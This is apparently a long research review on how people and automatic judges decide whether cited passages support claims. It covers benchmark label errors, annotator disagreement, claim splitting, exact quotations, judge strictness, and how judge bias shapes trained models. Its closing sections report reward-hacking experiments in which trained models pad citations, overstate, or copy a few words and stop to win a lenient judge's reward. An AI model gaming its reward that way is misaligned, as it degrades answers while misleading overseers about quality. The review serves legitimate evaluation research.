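*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined the labels in 14 existing fact-checking benchmarks. The researchers filtered out statements that were too vague to check or nearly copied from the document, which left 1,749 items after balancing. Four models judged these items. The researchers picked out 344 on which a model disagreed with the human label and its reasoning passed three automatic checks. Two people read each of these, taking about four minutes per item.

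They concluded that 117 items had the wrong label (6.7% of all 1,749), 159 were ambiguous (9.1%), and the model was wrong on the other 68. Both percentages could be too low, because nobody inspected the remaining 1,405 items. They could also be too high, because the readers judged whether the model's reasoning was correct, and that reasoning may have persuaded them to agree with it in doubtful cases.

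The readers agreed on only 52.4% of the items at first, and went back over many of their answers to rule out slips. They classed an item as ambiguous if they still disagreed or if either saw a debatable point. These readers were researchers with plenty of time, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the remaining disagreement. But some human verdicts are wrong, including a few in the TREC study. Correcting the wrong labels and dropping the ambiguous items moved MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, from second to fifth place among nine models.

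### One label or several?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski want datasets to record the full range of verdicts, so that users can decide how to handle claims on which people are likely to disagree. This approach is still current. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) summarises the case for treating variation as meaningful and stresses the value of having annotators explain their labels as they choose them, because explanations added later by other people may not give the real reasons.

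Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, object that recording that judges disagree does not explain why. They propose that a system should first detect whether a pair of passage and claim is ambiguous, then identify the type of ambiguity, write out the possible readings, and judge each one separately. For example, "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary", but not if Mary is a celebrity he admires from afar. They concede that they have not tested the proposal, that no existing dataset marks types of ambiguity for this purpose, and that some disagreement comes from error or poor instructions.

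Their approach would tell an overseer more than a vote count, but it depends on deciding what counts as ambiguous. In another of their examples, an organisation hopes to take on 25 or 35 more people when its new building opens, and the claim is that it already has a waiting list. They call this ambiguous because some readers infer a waiting list. Someone checking a citation could reasonably say the passage is clear and those readers are guessing.

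The traditional alternative is adjudication, in which annotators discuss their reasons and settle on one label. A single label helps because a verdict often has to lead to a decision, such as whether to publish a sentence, and a 60–40 split leaves that decision open. Discussion also exposes misreadings that would be counted as opinions in a vote. But annotators may give way to a confident colleague, and the final label doesn't show whether anyone objected. Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept the second round anonymous to reduce such group effects, and did not require the annotators to agree.

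The two sides are partly describing different tasks. Nie and colleagues accept that a single correct answer may suit educational tests, which measure well-defined knowledge or norms, but argue that ordinary understanding of language has no such standard. Citation checking falls between the two. If the instructions forbid outside knowledge, a golf fan who accepts the claim about Nicklaus and the Masters has made a mistake, however natural the inference, and adjudication should correct it. But no such rule determines whether "in 2007" dates the protests in Zhangzhou or the factory's relocation. Forcing a single label there would discard the judges' most useful finding, that the sentence has two readings.

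### Can models predict the split?

If a model could predict how 100 people would vote, nobody would need to recruit them. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that the probabilities a model assigned to its labels poorly matched the spread of human ratings, and Nie and colleagues found the same with several models in 2020. Those models are long outdated, but newer ones still have trouble. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) tested step-by-step reasoning models on 210 inferences about what was likely, each rated by at least 25 people. The models' answers didn't match the distribution of human judgements and varied less than people's did.

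Spotting mistakes may be easier for a model than reproducing legitimate differences. Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave GPT-4 the annotators' explanations and had it rate how plausible each label was. Of the 100 labels it rated least plausible, 46 were errors, compared with 47 when the annotators' judgements of one another's labels were used instead. People still did better over the full ranking.

### From sentence pairs to cited claims

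The sentence-pair studies show that careful people can read the same words differently, and there is no reason to think citations are an exception. The studies' percentages are much harder to apply to citations, because ChaosNLI and VariErr consist of pairs that had already divided annotators. Real differences are probably more common in those pairs than in an ordinary sample of citations.

Some of the disagreements also wouldn't matter when judging only whether a passage supports a claim. Jiang and de Marneffe counted 604 ChaosNLI prose pairs on which no label won 60 votes. On 205 of them, about a third, only neutral and contradiction had substantial backing, and both labels mean "not supported".

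Instructions differ too. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave little guidance because they wanted to know what people infer on their own. Citation judges usually have to apply a stricter standard, under which some natural differences in reading count as errors.

Longer passages probably make carelessness a more likely cause of disagreement, because they give judges more chances to miss something. The typical ChaosNLI annotator spent 10 to 13 seconds on an item, while Seo and colleagues' readers needed about four minutes. In AmbiFC, kappa was 0.52 for the introductions of Wikipedia articles but lower for later sections, where Thorne and colleagues say relevant information was sparser and harder to find. A split over a long passage is therefore more likely to mean that one judge overlooked a sentence. Asking each judge to point to the words they relied on would be an easy way to find out.

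## Can better instructions, smaller claims or exact quotations remove the disagreement?

Better instructions, smaller claims and exact quotations can each reduce disagreement, and a clinical study of exact quotations found very little left. None removes it completely, because each requires a new decision, such as which rule to adopt, where to cut a sentence or how much of the source to quote.

### Training and written rules

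Training settles recurring cases in advance. After their pilot, the AIS annotators kept a list of cases they found hard to judge. Rashkin and colleagues ruled on those cases and added the recurring patterns to the guidelines. A project lead from the annotation team audited samples of the finished verdicts.

For news summaries, audited quality rose from 0.67 in the first batch to 0.87, 0.94 and then 1.00, where it stayed for the last four batches. The first figure means little because the lead checked only 6% of 88 verdicts, about five or six. The later ones are more convincing because the lead found no errors in roughly 180 verdicts. But Rashkin and colleagues noticed that quality looked lower when the lead checked more verdicts. They consider the most representative figure to be the 0.96 for table descriptions, where the lead checked about a quarter of the verdicts.

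Writing down reasons takes a lot of time. Annotators took an average of 687 seconds per summary in the pilot, compared with 308 seconds at the start of the main study, when they no longer had to give reasons.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) reports agreement among three annotators on a related task, deciding whether sentences from a chatbot's answers contained factual claims. The annotators discussed their disagreements after practice rounds, and alpha rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round.

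Neither result shows that the agreed rule is right. The AIS auditor came from the annotators' own team and presumably applied the same guidelines. Annotators would therefore pass the audit by following the guidelines on, for example, whether a surname is enough to identify someone, even if the guidelines were wrong. Rashkin and colleagues argue that consistency matters most when the aim is to rank systems, which is reasonable, because a slightly odd rule affects every system. Consistency is less reassuring for an overseer who has to act on a single verdict.

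### Splitting a sentence

Another remedy is to split each sentence into small claims and judge them one at a time. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, use an invented sentence: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Suppose it cites a passage that calls Babbage an English mathematician and philosopher. Two of the splits they discuss would give these results:

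| Small claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| He was a mathematician / He was a philosopher / He was a food critic / He was French | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| He was a French mathematician / He was a philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |

The four-way split is more useful than a single verdict of "partial support" because it shows that the passage contradicts "French" and doesn't mention food. But the table also shows that two judges who interpret the passage the same way can report 50% and 0% because they divide the sentence in different places.

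Splitting sentences into single facts may help people agree. The clinicians in the hospital study agreed more often on single facts than on whole sentences, though probably in part because splitting removed vague statements.

Wanner and colleagues tested seven ways of splitting text into small claims on the same 6,000 biographies written by twelve models. They scored the biographies with FActScore, which measures the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, depending only on how they split the text.

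One method, which relied on a grammatical parser, accounts for most of that range. It produced claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. The other six methods, which all prompted a language model, gave averages between 33.0% and 35.3%, even though some produced twice as many claims as others. GPT-4 ranked first under those six methods but third under the parser, behind ChatGPT and the open model Alpaca 65B.

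To catch bad splits, Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any small claim that the original sentence doesn't support. This is sensible, but it requires a judgement of support before the judge looks at the cited passage.

### Where to stop

Splitting a claim into smaller ones has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson start with the claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It divides into one claim per state, but someone could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and "California exists". *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) notes that researchers have long disagreed about what makes a claim "atomic". It borrows a definition from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, in which an atomic claim gives a property of one individual or a relation between individuals.

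Some sentences lose meaning when they are split into smaller claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. A passage might support the claims that Johnson was impeached and that impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct, without supporting the claim that the first led to the second.

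Overlapping claims cause a different problem. Song and colleagues show an earlier system splitting one sentence into four claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A passage that says only that the house is a Napoleonic museum would support the first two claims, but a judge checking the whole sentence would find it unsupported.

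### Putting the verdicts back together

An overseer usually wants a verdict on the whole sentence, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the verdicts on the smaller claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) says splitting should help because an automatic judge may accept a whole claim when the passage strongly supports two parts of it and contradicts a third. But the paper describes its combining rule in two incompatible ways. The first takes the most common verdict among the smaller claims, and the second rejects the sentence if the passage contradicts any of them. For the Babbage sentence split into four claims, the first rule gives "supported" and the second gives "contradicted".

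The strict rule is closer to what "fully supported" means, and it gives the same result for both Babbage splits. But mistakes add up under this rule. If a judge wrongly rejected one small claim in ten and the errors were independent, the judge would reject 27% of fully supported sentences that contain three small claims.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, soften the rule for this reason. Their automatic judges score each small claim from 0 to 1, and the sentence passes if the harmonic mean of the scores is above 0.5. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so one low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a mean of 4 / (3/0.9 + 1/0.2) = 0.48, so the sentence fails. If a different split turns the three well-supported claims into seven, each still scoring 0.9, the mean rises to 0.63 and the sentence passes,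 even though the evidence for the doubtful claim hasn't changed.

### Does splitting make automatic judges more accurate?

Hu, Long and Wang tested several methods of splitting claims with automatic judges of different strengths. The table shows the judges' balanced accuracy on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%.

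| Splitting method | Small claims per original claim | AlignScore (weaker judge) | MiniCheck (stronger judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 54.8% | 80.0% |
| VeriScore | 2.6 | 52.2% | 74.7% |
| WiCE | 3.1 | 56.3% | 76.8% |
| FActScore | 3.9 | 56.9% | 71.1% |

Splitting helped the weaker judge slightly with two of the three methods, though that judge was barely better than guessing anyway. It hurt the stronger judge every time. Hu, Long and Wang explain this as a trade-off:

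change in accuracy = A(small) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

*A*(small) and *A*(whole) are the judge's accuracy on small and whole claims. *E* is the error introduced by splitting a claim and searching repeatedly, and *e* is the error from a single search. Suppose *E* is 0.10 and *e* is 0.02. A weak judge whose accuracy rises from 0.60 on whole claims to 0.75 on small ones gains about 9 percentage points overall. A strong judge whose accuracy rises only from 0.85 to 0.90 loses about 2 points. These numbers are illustrative, since Hu, Long and Wang did not measure either source of error separately.

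Part of the extra error came from searching for new evidence for every small claim, which someone checking a citation doesn't need to do. But *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the stronger judge in the table, had already tested splitting claims with fixed documents. Splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and did not consistently help specialised models, at two to four times the cost.

Later experiments suggest that the evidence has to be divided along with the claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims improved results on one dataset when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence, but barely helped when each came with the evidence for the whole claim. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some questions led the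 model to focus on side issues.

Models can fix some of the errors they make when splitting an answer into smaller claims. Hu, Long and Wang found that models dropped causes and contrasts, left pronouns unclear, repeated themselves and sometimes changed the meaning. On a set of ChatGPT answers, having a model review its own splits raised balanced accuracy with FActScore's method from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% for unsplit answers. *VetScore* (2026), a test of veterinary answers with citations, found problems in only 11 of 120 splits. Five of the 11 slightly changed the meaning, and correcting all 11 barely altered the average score.

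Obvious mistakes may therefore become a minor problem as models improve. Researchers will still have to choose how finely to split claims, and *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) points out that they usually leave this underspecified. A fixed rule also works poorly when some sentences contain many more facts than others. Most of these experiments compared automatic judges with existing labels, so they don't show whether two people would agree more often after a claim is split.

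### Rewriting claims to stand alone

A small claim often needs some context from the original sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. A system might extract "John Smith supports government regulations", which makes sense by itself. But if Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, a fact-checker could find evidence of that and wrongly reject the original sentence.

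Some researchers argue that people can't reliably tell in advance whether a claim has enough context. They propose writing a second version with as much context as possible and checking both. If the verdicts differ, the missing context is treated as a problem. This makes the test less subjective, but someone still has to write the fuller version and judge the evidence for both.

Their own system, Claimify, also looks for sentences with more than one reading. One example is a sentence stating that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, which could mean that both companies benefited in both areas or that each benefited in one. If the context says that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, Claimify can choose the second reading. If the context calls both companies only "environmental pioneers", Claimify labels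 the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it.

Claimify discards a sentence unless a group of readers would probably agree on what it means. This avoids forcing a verdict on sentences like the one about the Zhangzhou factory, but it requires a model to predict the agreement that the judges lack. Any clear claims in a discarded sentence are lost too, so an overseer who looks only at the final score could miss checkable errors. Claimify is more transparent about the words it infers, which it puts in square brackets so that a judge can see exactly what the rewriting added. For example, "John has called for peace" may become "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

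### Exact quotations

A judge who has to search a long passage may overlook the relevant line. *Verifiable by Construction* largely removed that problem by asking models to copy the supporting words next to each claim. Fourteen models answered 222 clinical questions using American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. A program checked that each quotation appeared in the guideline, allowing for small formatting differences and for cuts marked with an ellipsis. The judge then saw only the question, the claim and the quotation.

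The two annotators who graded 70 of these pairs had not seen the model judge's labels. They agreed with each other (kappa 0.85) about as closely as they agreed with the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (kappas 0.86 and 0.81). People and GPT-4o agreed much less closely at TREC.

The researchers had balanced the sample by the model's own labels, with 30 pairs labelled fully supported, 30 partly supported and 10 neither. The full results suggest that this did not make agreement look better than it would be on ordinary answers. Across all 7,049 claims with a valid quotation, the model labelled about 55% fully supported, 43% partly supported and under 2% neither. If the 70 pairs are typical of their labels, adjusting the sample to that mix gives kappas of about 0.88 and 0.85 between the annotators and the model.

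The study is therefore good evidence that careful judges can agree closely, even on partial support. But the sample was small, and both annotators were co-authors of the paper, so they probably shared an understanding of the grades. Clinical guidelines also tend to state recommendations explicitly, which must make them easier to judge than a magazine article about someone's relationships.

Exact quotations did not make every judge equally strict. On the full set of answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a kappa of 0.79 with GPT-5 mini but only 0.65 with Grok 4.3. Grok was stricter, rating 54% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's quoted claims as fully supported, while DeepSeek rated 74% of them that way.

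Another difficulty in the main results is that models often quote too little. Claude Opus 5 attached valid quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but those quotations fully supported only 37.1% of all its claims. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. One claim in an Opus 5 answer was that a woman should be counselled about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the risk, but not the 12-week starting point.

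Most of the missing support was in text the models had already read. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims that were supported rose to 85.1%. A judge who read only the quotation and a judge who read the whole section could therefore disagree on many claims and both be right about the text they read.

Someone has to decide how much a model should quote. Telling models to choose quotations that supported every point of a claim raised the share of quoted claims with full support by an average of 11.3 percentage points, but it also made the quotations about 27% longer. Longer quotations give the judge more to read, and a model that quoted the whole section would bring back the original problem. Shorter claims might work better. Quotations fully supported 59% of Opus 5's quoted claims of under 25 words, but only 28% of those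 with 35 words or more.

A short quotation can also omit a condition. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug only for patients with diabetes, then gives the dose in the next sentence. A quotation of the second sentence could fully support a claim about the dose that never mentions diabetes. The program would confirm that the quotation matches the guideline, and two judges would probably agree that it supports the claim, but neither could tell that the claim was misleading without opening the guideline.

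### Translation into formal logic

A program can check whether one statement follows from another if someone first translates both into formal logic. For the claim about George Harrison's age, the translation might contain his date of birth, the release date of *Wonderwall Music*, and a rule for calculating ages. Any correct program would then work out that he was 25, because this step is mechanical.

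The translation requires judgment. The translator has to decide that "his debut solo album" means Harrison's album. The translator also has to add a rule connecting green jackets to the Masters, or the program will find no support in a passage about six green jackets for the claim that Jack Nicklaus won the tournament six times. The sentence about the Zhangzhou factory needs a different formula for each reading of "in 2007", and the program can't determine which one the writer meant.

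Ordinary phrases can also be hard to split correctly. Wanner and colleagues draw on a theory that breaks the logical form of a sentence into simple statements, each about one thing or a relation between two. This works for "French mathematician", who is both French and a mathematician, but not for "former champion", who may not be a champion now. The parser's "Rights are civil" is a mistake of this kind. They used the theory to write 21 worked examples for a language model to imitate, and left the final judgement of support to another model rather than a logic program.

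Formal translation makes some disagreements easier to find. Two people who disagree about Nicklaus could compare their formulas and see that only one had added the rule about green jackets. But before they can rely on the program's answer, they have to agree that the formulas mean the same as the original passage and claim. Reaching that agreement is at least as hard as deciding whether the passage supports the claim.

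## Do automatic judges agree better than people?

Automatic judges probably don't agree better than people. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025), a study of AI video search, three models gave the same verdict on 87.7% of nearly 12,000 claims, and two people agreed on 87.8% of a sample of 49. Automatic judges mostly agree about which citations to accept, but they often flag different ones as unsupported. When they agree, they may all have made the same mistake.

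### How a score becomes a verdict

Most automatic judges are either trained entailment models or prompted language models. A trained entailment model is usually small and learns from labelled sentence pairs, such as the photo-caption dataset of Bowman and colleagues. It takes the passage and the claim as input and outputs a probability that the passage entails the claim. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that takes written instructions with the passage and claim, and outputs a verdict as text.

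An entailment model outputs a probability, and someone has to choose a cut-off to turn it into a verdict. Suppose that, given the paragraph about George Harrison, a model assigns 0.95 to the claim that his first solo album came out in November 1968, which the paragraph states, and 0.60 to the claim that he was 25 at the time, which requires subtraction. With a cut-off of 0.5, both claims count as supported. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 reverses the verdict on his age, although the model's probabilities are the same. A higher cut-off catches more unsupported claims but also rejects more supported ones.

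A prompted model's verdicts also depend on how its instructions are worded. Under the prompt in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a claim fails if its facts are "contradicted, missing, or unverifiable". Under the prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, a claim can get the top grade of "fully supported" when the source backs "most information in the statement". A claim with one invented detail among five could fail under the first prompt and get the top grade under the second.

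Asking a model to explain its reasoning can change how strict it is. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-4 in *AttributionBench*, a benchmark with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. On the benchmark's hardest dataset, GPT-4 wrongly accepted 32.8% of all items and wrongly rejected 8.0%. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it wrongly accepted 26.3% and wrongly rejected 13.9%. Its total error rate barely changed, from 40.8% to 40.2%, but more of the errors were wrong rejections.

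*AttributionBench* found that GPT-3.5 scored only about 80% even after training on the task. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-3.5, so the paper is now mainly of historical interest, but one of its findings still matters. Li and colleagues examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors and traced 26.8% to the human annotators having seen the whole web page while the model was given only an extract.

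### The same citations under different judges

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, measured how much a reported error rate depends on the judge. They had four open models answer questions about scientific literature, using the prompts of two research assistants, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and a plain baseline. Five automatic judges then checked the citations.

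The share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% under the most lenient judge to about 18% under the strictest. Part of that range reflects differences between the systems, but on the same outputs the strictest judge's rate was three to six times the most lenient judge's. A developer could report either figure honestly, so two published rates are comparable only if they come from the same judge and procedure.

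To see which judges were making mistakes, Goo and colleagues tested all five on 208 pairs from SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels.

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

AttrScore-3B is a small model that Yue and colleagues trained to judge citations, RAGAS is an evaluation toolkit, and DeBERTa-NLI is a trained entailment model. DeBERTa-NLI was the strictest and rejected three-quarters of the supported claims. Goo and colleagues conclude that much of the rise from 3% to 18% comes from wrongly rejecting sound citations.

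They are probably right about the direction, but we can't tell from the SciFact figures how large the effect is. If DeBERTa-NLI had rejected three-quarters of the sound citations in the research assistants' answers, it would have flagged far more than 18% of them, so SciFact must be much harder for it than ordinary citations. The true rate is unknown without human labels for the answers.

Three of the judges, AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI, also produced scores. On SciFact, all three were about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Given one claim of each kind, picked at random, they scored the supported claim higher 87% to 90% of the time. This suggests that the three judges differ largely in where they set the cut-off for calling a claim supported.

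When Goo and colleagues compared the same three judges on 300 cited sentences, the stricter judges did not flag everything that the more lenient judges flagged, so the judges differed in more than their cut-offs. The paper's percentages imply that AttrScore-3B flagged 13 sentences, GPT-4o flagged 20 and DeBERTa-NLI flagged 53. The last column below shows the highest possible agreement on "unsupported", given how many sentences each judge flagged.

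| Judges | Flagged by both | Agreement on "supported" | Agreement on "unsupported" | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI | 9 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o | 5 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| DeBERTa-NLI and GPT-4o | 11 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Differences in strictness explain most of the disagreement between AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI, because one flagged 13 sentences and the other 53, so most of the 53 could not match. Strictness doesn't explain the disagreement between AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o, which flagged similar numbers of sentences but mostly different ones, with only five in common. With so few flags, these figures are imprecise. For AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o, the 95% confidence interval for agreement on "unsupported" runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

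Kappa for the three pairs of automatic judges was between 0.22 and 0.26, well below the AIS annotators' alpha of 0.74 on table descriptions. The annotators also accepted most of those descriptions. But they had trained together, whereas the automatic judges came from different developers, so the gap is better evidence of the value of a shared standard than of a difference between people and machines.

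### Three models with one prompt

Giving every model the same instructions doesn't make them equally strict. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello collected 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 checked each claim against the video's transcript, title, description and upload date, using identical prompts.

Depending on the subject, GPT-5.2 found 12.2% to 18.7% of the claims unsupported, while the other two models found 3.7% to 6.5%. Most of the difference comes from one label, "overstated", which the prompt defined as exaggerating the certainty or scope of the evidence. GPT-5.2 applied it to 60% to 66% of the claims it flagged. The other models mostly flagged details they couldn't find in the source. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's rate would fall from 18.7% to about 7.4% without the "overstated" claims.

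People also differ over how much exaggeration to accept. One annotator labelled 102 of the claims and disagreed with GPT-5.2 on 18. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 of those 18 claims when the annotator accepted them, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute to its stricter treatment of overstatement. Grok showed the opposite pattern, accepting 14 claims that the same annotator rejected and rejecting 6 that the annotator accepted. A second annotator, who labelled 101 other claims, agreed with GPT-5.2 94.1% of the time. Because the two annotators judged different samples, it isn't clear whether the second was stricter or had easier claims.

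The agreement rates, 87.7% for the models and 87.8% for the people, are misleadingly similar. The models judged the full set, in which most claims were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. The people's sample contained a much larger share of claims that a model had flagged. Corrected for chance, the models' agreement is roughly 0.4, and the people's would be about 0.75 if half of their 49 claims were unsupported. The sample is too small to prove that people agree better, but it gives no reason to think that models do.

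Some of the claims may have had support that none of the judges could see, such as a figure that a presenter showed on screen but didn't read aloud. In a separate test of about 1,000 claims, roughly 125 more passed when Gemini 3 Flash watched the videos as well as reading the text.

### False acceptance, false rejection and drift

Leung and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC studied which kinds of mistakes judges make. They started with a long report on 25 topics, including beekeeping and black holes, and introduced errors into about 60% of its cited claims. In one example, the claim was that a Taylor series is a finite sum, but the cited calculus textbook describes it as an infinite one.

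The report contained 624 pairs of claim and citation. Six models judged whether the source in each pair was relevant and whether it supported the claim, a total of 1,248 decisions. The models disagreed on 378 of these, 263 about relevance and 115 about support. A human reviewer checked all the decisions and settled the disputed ones.

Models disagreed more on the relevance question partly because its wording led them to interpret it differently. Its criteria included whether the source provided "supporting information", so they disagreed about pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim.

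Leung and colleagues then compared eight models with the resulting reference labels, using three measures of bias:

- The false acceptance rate is the share of unsupported claims that the judge accepts.
- The false rejection rate is the share of supported claims that the judge rejects.
- Pass-rate drift is the share of all claims that the judge accepts, minus the share that the reference labels accept. It is positive for a lenient judge and negative for a strict one.

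Large differences in these measures may not show up in an overall accuracy score. The table compares two of the eight models on factual support, with counts calculated from the published scores. F1 combines the share of the judge's acceptances that are correct with the share of supported claims it accepts.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted | 94 | 61 |
| Supported claims rejected | 21 | 54 |
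| Unsupported claims accepted | 71 | 12 |
| Unsupported claims rejected | 438 | 497 |
| False acceptance rate | 14% | 2% |
| False rejection rate | 18% | 47% |
| Pass-rate drift | +8 points | −7 points |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same F1 score, but they make very different errors. GPT-5.4-mini accepted about six times as many bad citations as GPT-OSS-120B, which rejected nearly half of the good ones. Drift alone can also mislead, because a judge that wrongly accepts 50 claims and wrongly rejects 50 others has a drift of zero.

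The effect of these error rates depends on how many citations are sound. Only 18.4% of the claims in this report were supported according to the reference labels, because the researchers had deliberately filled it with errors. If the same error rates held for 1,000 citations, 900 of them sound, GPT-OSS-120B would wrongly reject about 420 and GPT-5.4-mini about 165.

The reference labels may favour the models that helped propose them. Two of the eight models tested, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the six that proposed the labels. When all six agreed, these two would match the label almost automatically. Opus 4.6's F1 for support fell from 0.750 on the full set to 0.672 on the disputed decisions, while the score of GPT-5.4-mini, which had not helped propose the labels, rose from 0.671 to 0.780. The ranking on the full set is therefore weak evidence about which model judges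 hard cases best.

### How a judge's bias gets into a model

Developers also use support verdicts to train the models that write cited answers. The training usually repeats a simple cycle:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The judge checks the claims in each answer, and the answer earns a reward, such as the share of its claims that the judge accepts.
3. The training program adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

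After many cycles, the model produces more of whatever the judge accepts. Suppose a passage reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in one small trial. One answer says exactly that, and another says that the drug lowers blood pressure. A lenient judge accepts both, so the support reward doesn't favour the careful wording. If another part of the reward favours confident answers, the overstated version will earn a higher total reward.

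A strict judge causes a different problem. If it rejects every claim that requires subtraction, an answer that gives Harrison's age as 25 gets no credit, while one that repeats the album's release date gets full marks. The model learns to repeat the passage even when the user wanted to know his age.

Training doesn't pass every flaw in a judge on to the model. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a pattern only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. In that study, only 19 of a starting model's 174,760 responses used any of 14 types of trick that might fool a judge. Overstated claims are far more common, at least by GPT-5.2's standard, so if a judge accepts them, training has many more examples to reinforce.

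Leung and colleagues expect models trained with a judge that has a high false acceptance rate to learn to exploit it, and models trained with a judge that has a high false rejection rate to learn to hedge or cite less. They measured the judges' biases but did not train a model with those judges. Three other groups ran training experiments in 2026, but none varied only the strictness of a citation judge.

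### What happened when researchers trained models

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions. Another model judged each answer against a list of criteria rather than a source. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which tended to be lenient, in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three stronger models then checked the results.

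At regular intervals, the researchers had three checkers review the criteria that the training judge had just started to accept. On medical questions, all three rejected 39% of GPT-4o-mini's new acceptances early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. An outside medical benchmark also showed a decline under GPT-4o-mini, with the model's score peaking partway through training and then losing a quarter of its improvement.

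The wrongly accepted criteria resemble the cases that divide human judges of citations. In 36% of these errors, the answer met only part of the criterion. In another 35%, the judge credited the answer with something it had left out or only implied. In most of the rest, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the lenient one made about seven times as many of these errors.

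Those checkers were also models, so they could have been wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task with exact answers. A model explained why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request, citing facts such as the user's role. A program could work out exactly which facts had determined the decision.

One deliberately lenient judge checked only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, and ignored unnecessary ones. A model trained with this judge cited more facts, in one case eight when only three mattered. Its score from the lenient judge reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact judge instead raised the true score to 0.871.

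Such padding could easily affect citations. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a method for training medical models, limits how many sources a model may retrieve, because a model could otherwise cite so many for each claim that one would probably support it. But Arunkumar and colleagues also found that using a language model as the judge did no harm in their setting, and that the damage from the lenient judge varied between repeat runs. Leniency seems to do the most harm when the model can easily produce more of what the judge overlooks.

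Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to citation checking in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded them for the share of sentences that a small automatic judge found supported. The judge counted a sentence as supported if it gave at least a 0.5 probability that it was. The table shows how one model, Qwen3.5-9B, changed.

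| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1% | 98.9% |
| Share of words copied from the passages | 38.8% | 72.8% |
| Average length | 74 words | 14 words |
| Score for containing the right answers | 45.5% | 27.6% |

The model had learned to copy a few words and stop. Pham and colleagues explain why with a short equation:

reward = *a* + *p* × (*c* − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of the model's own sentences that the judge accepts, *c* is the share of copied sentences it accepts, and *p* is the share of sentences that the model copies. If the judge accepts 80% of the model's own sentences and 96% of the copied ones, copying half of the answer raises the reward from 0.80 to 0.88 without making the model's own writing any more reliable.

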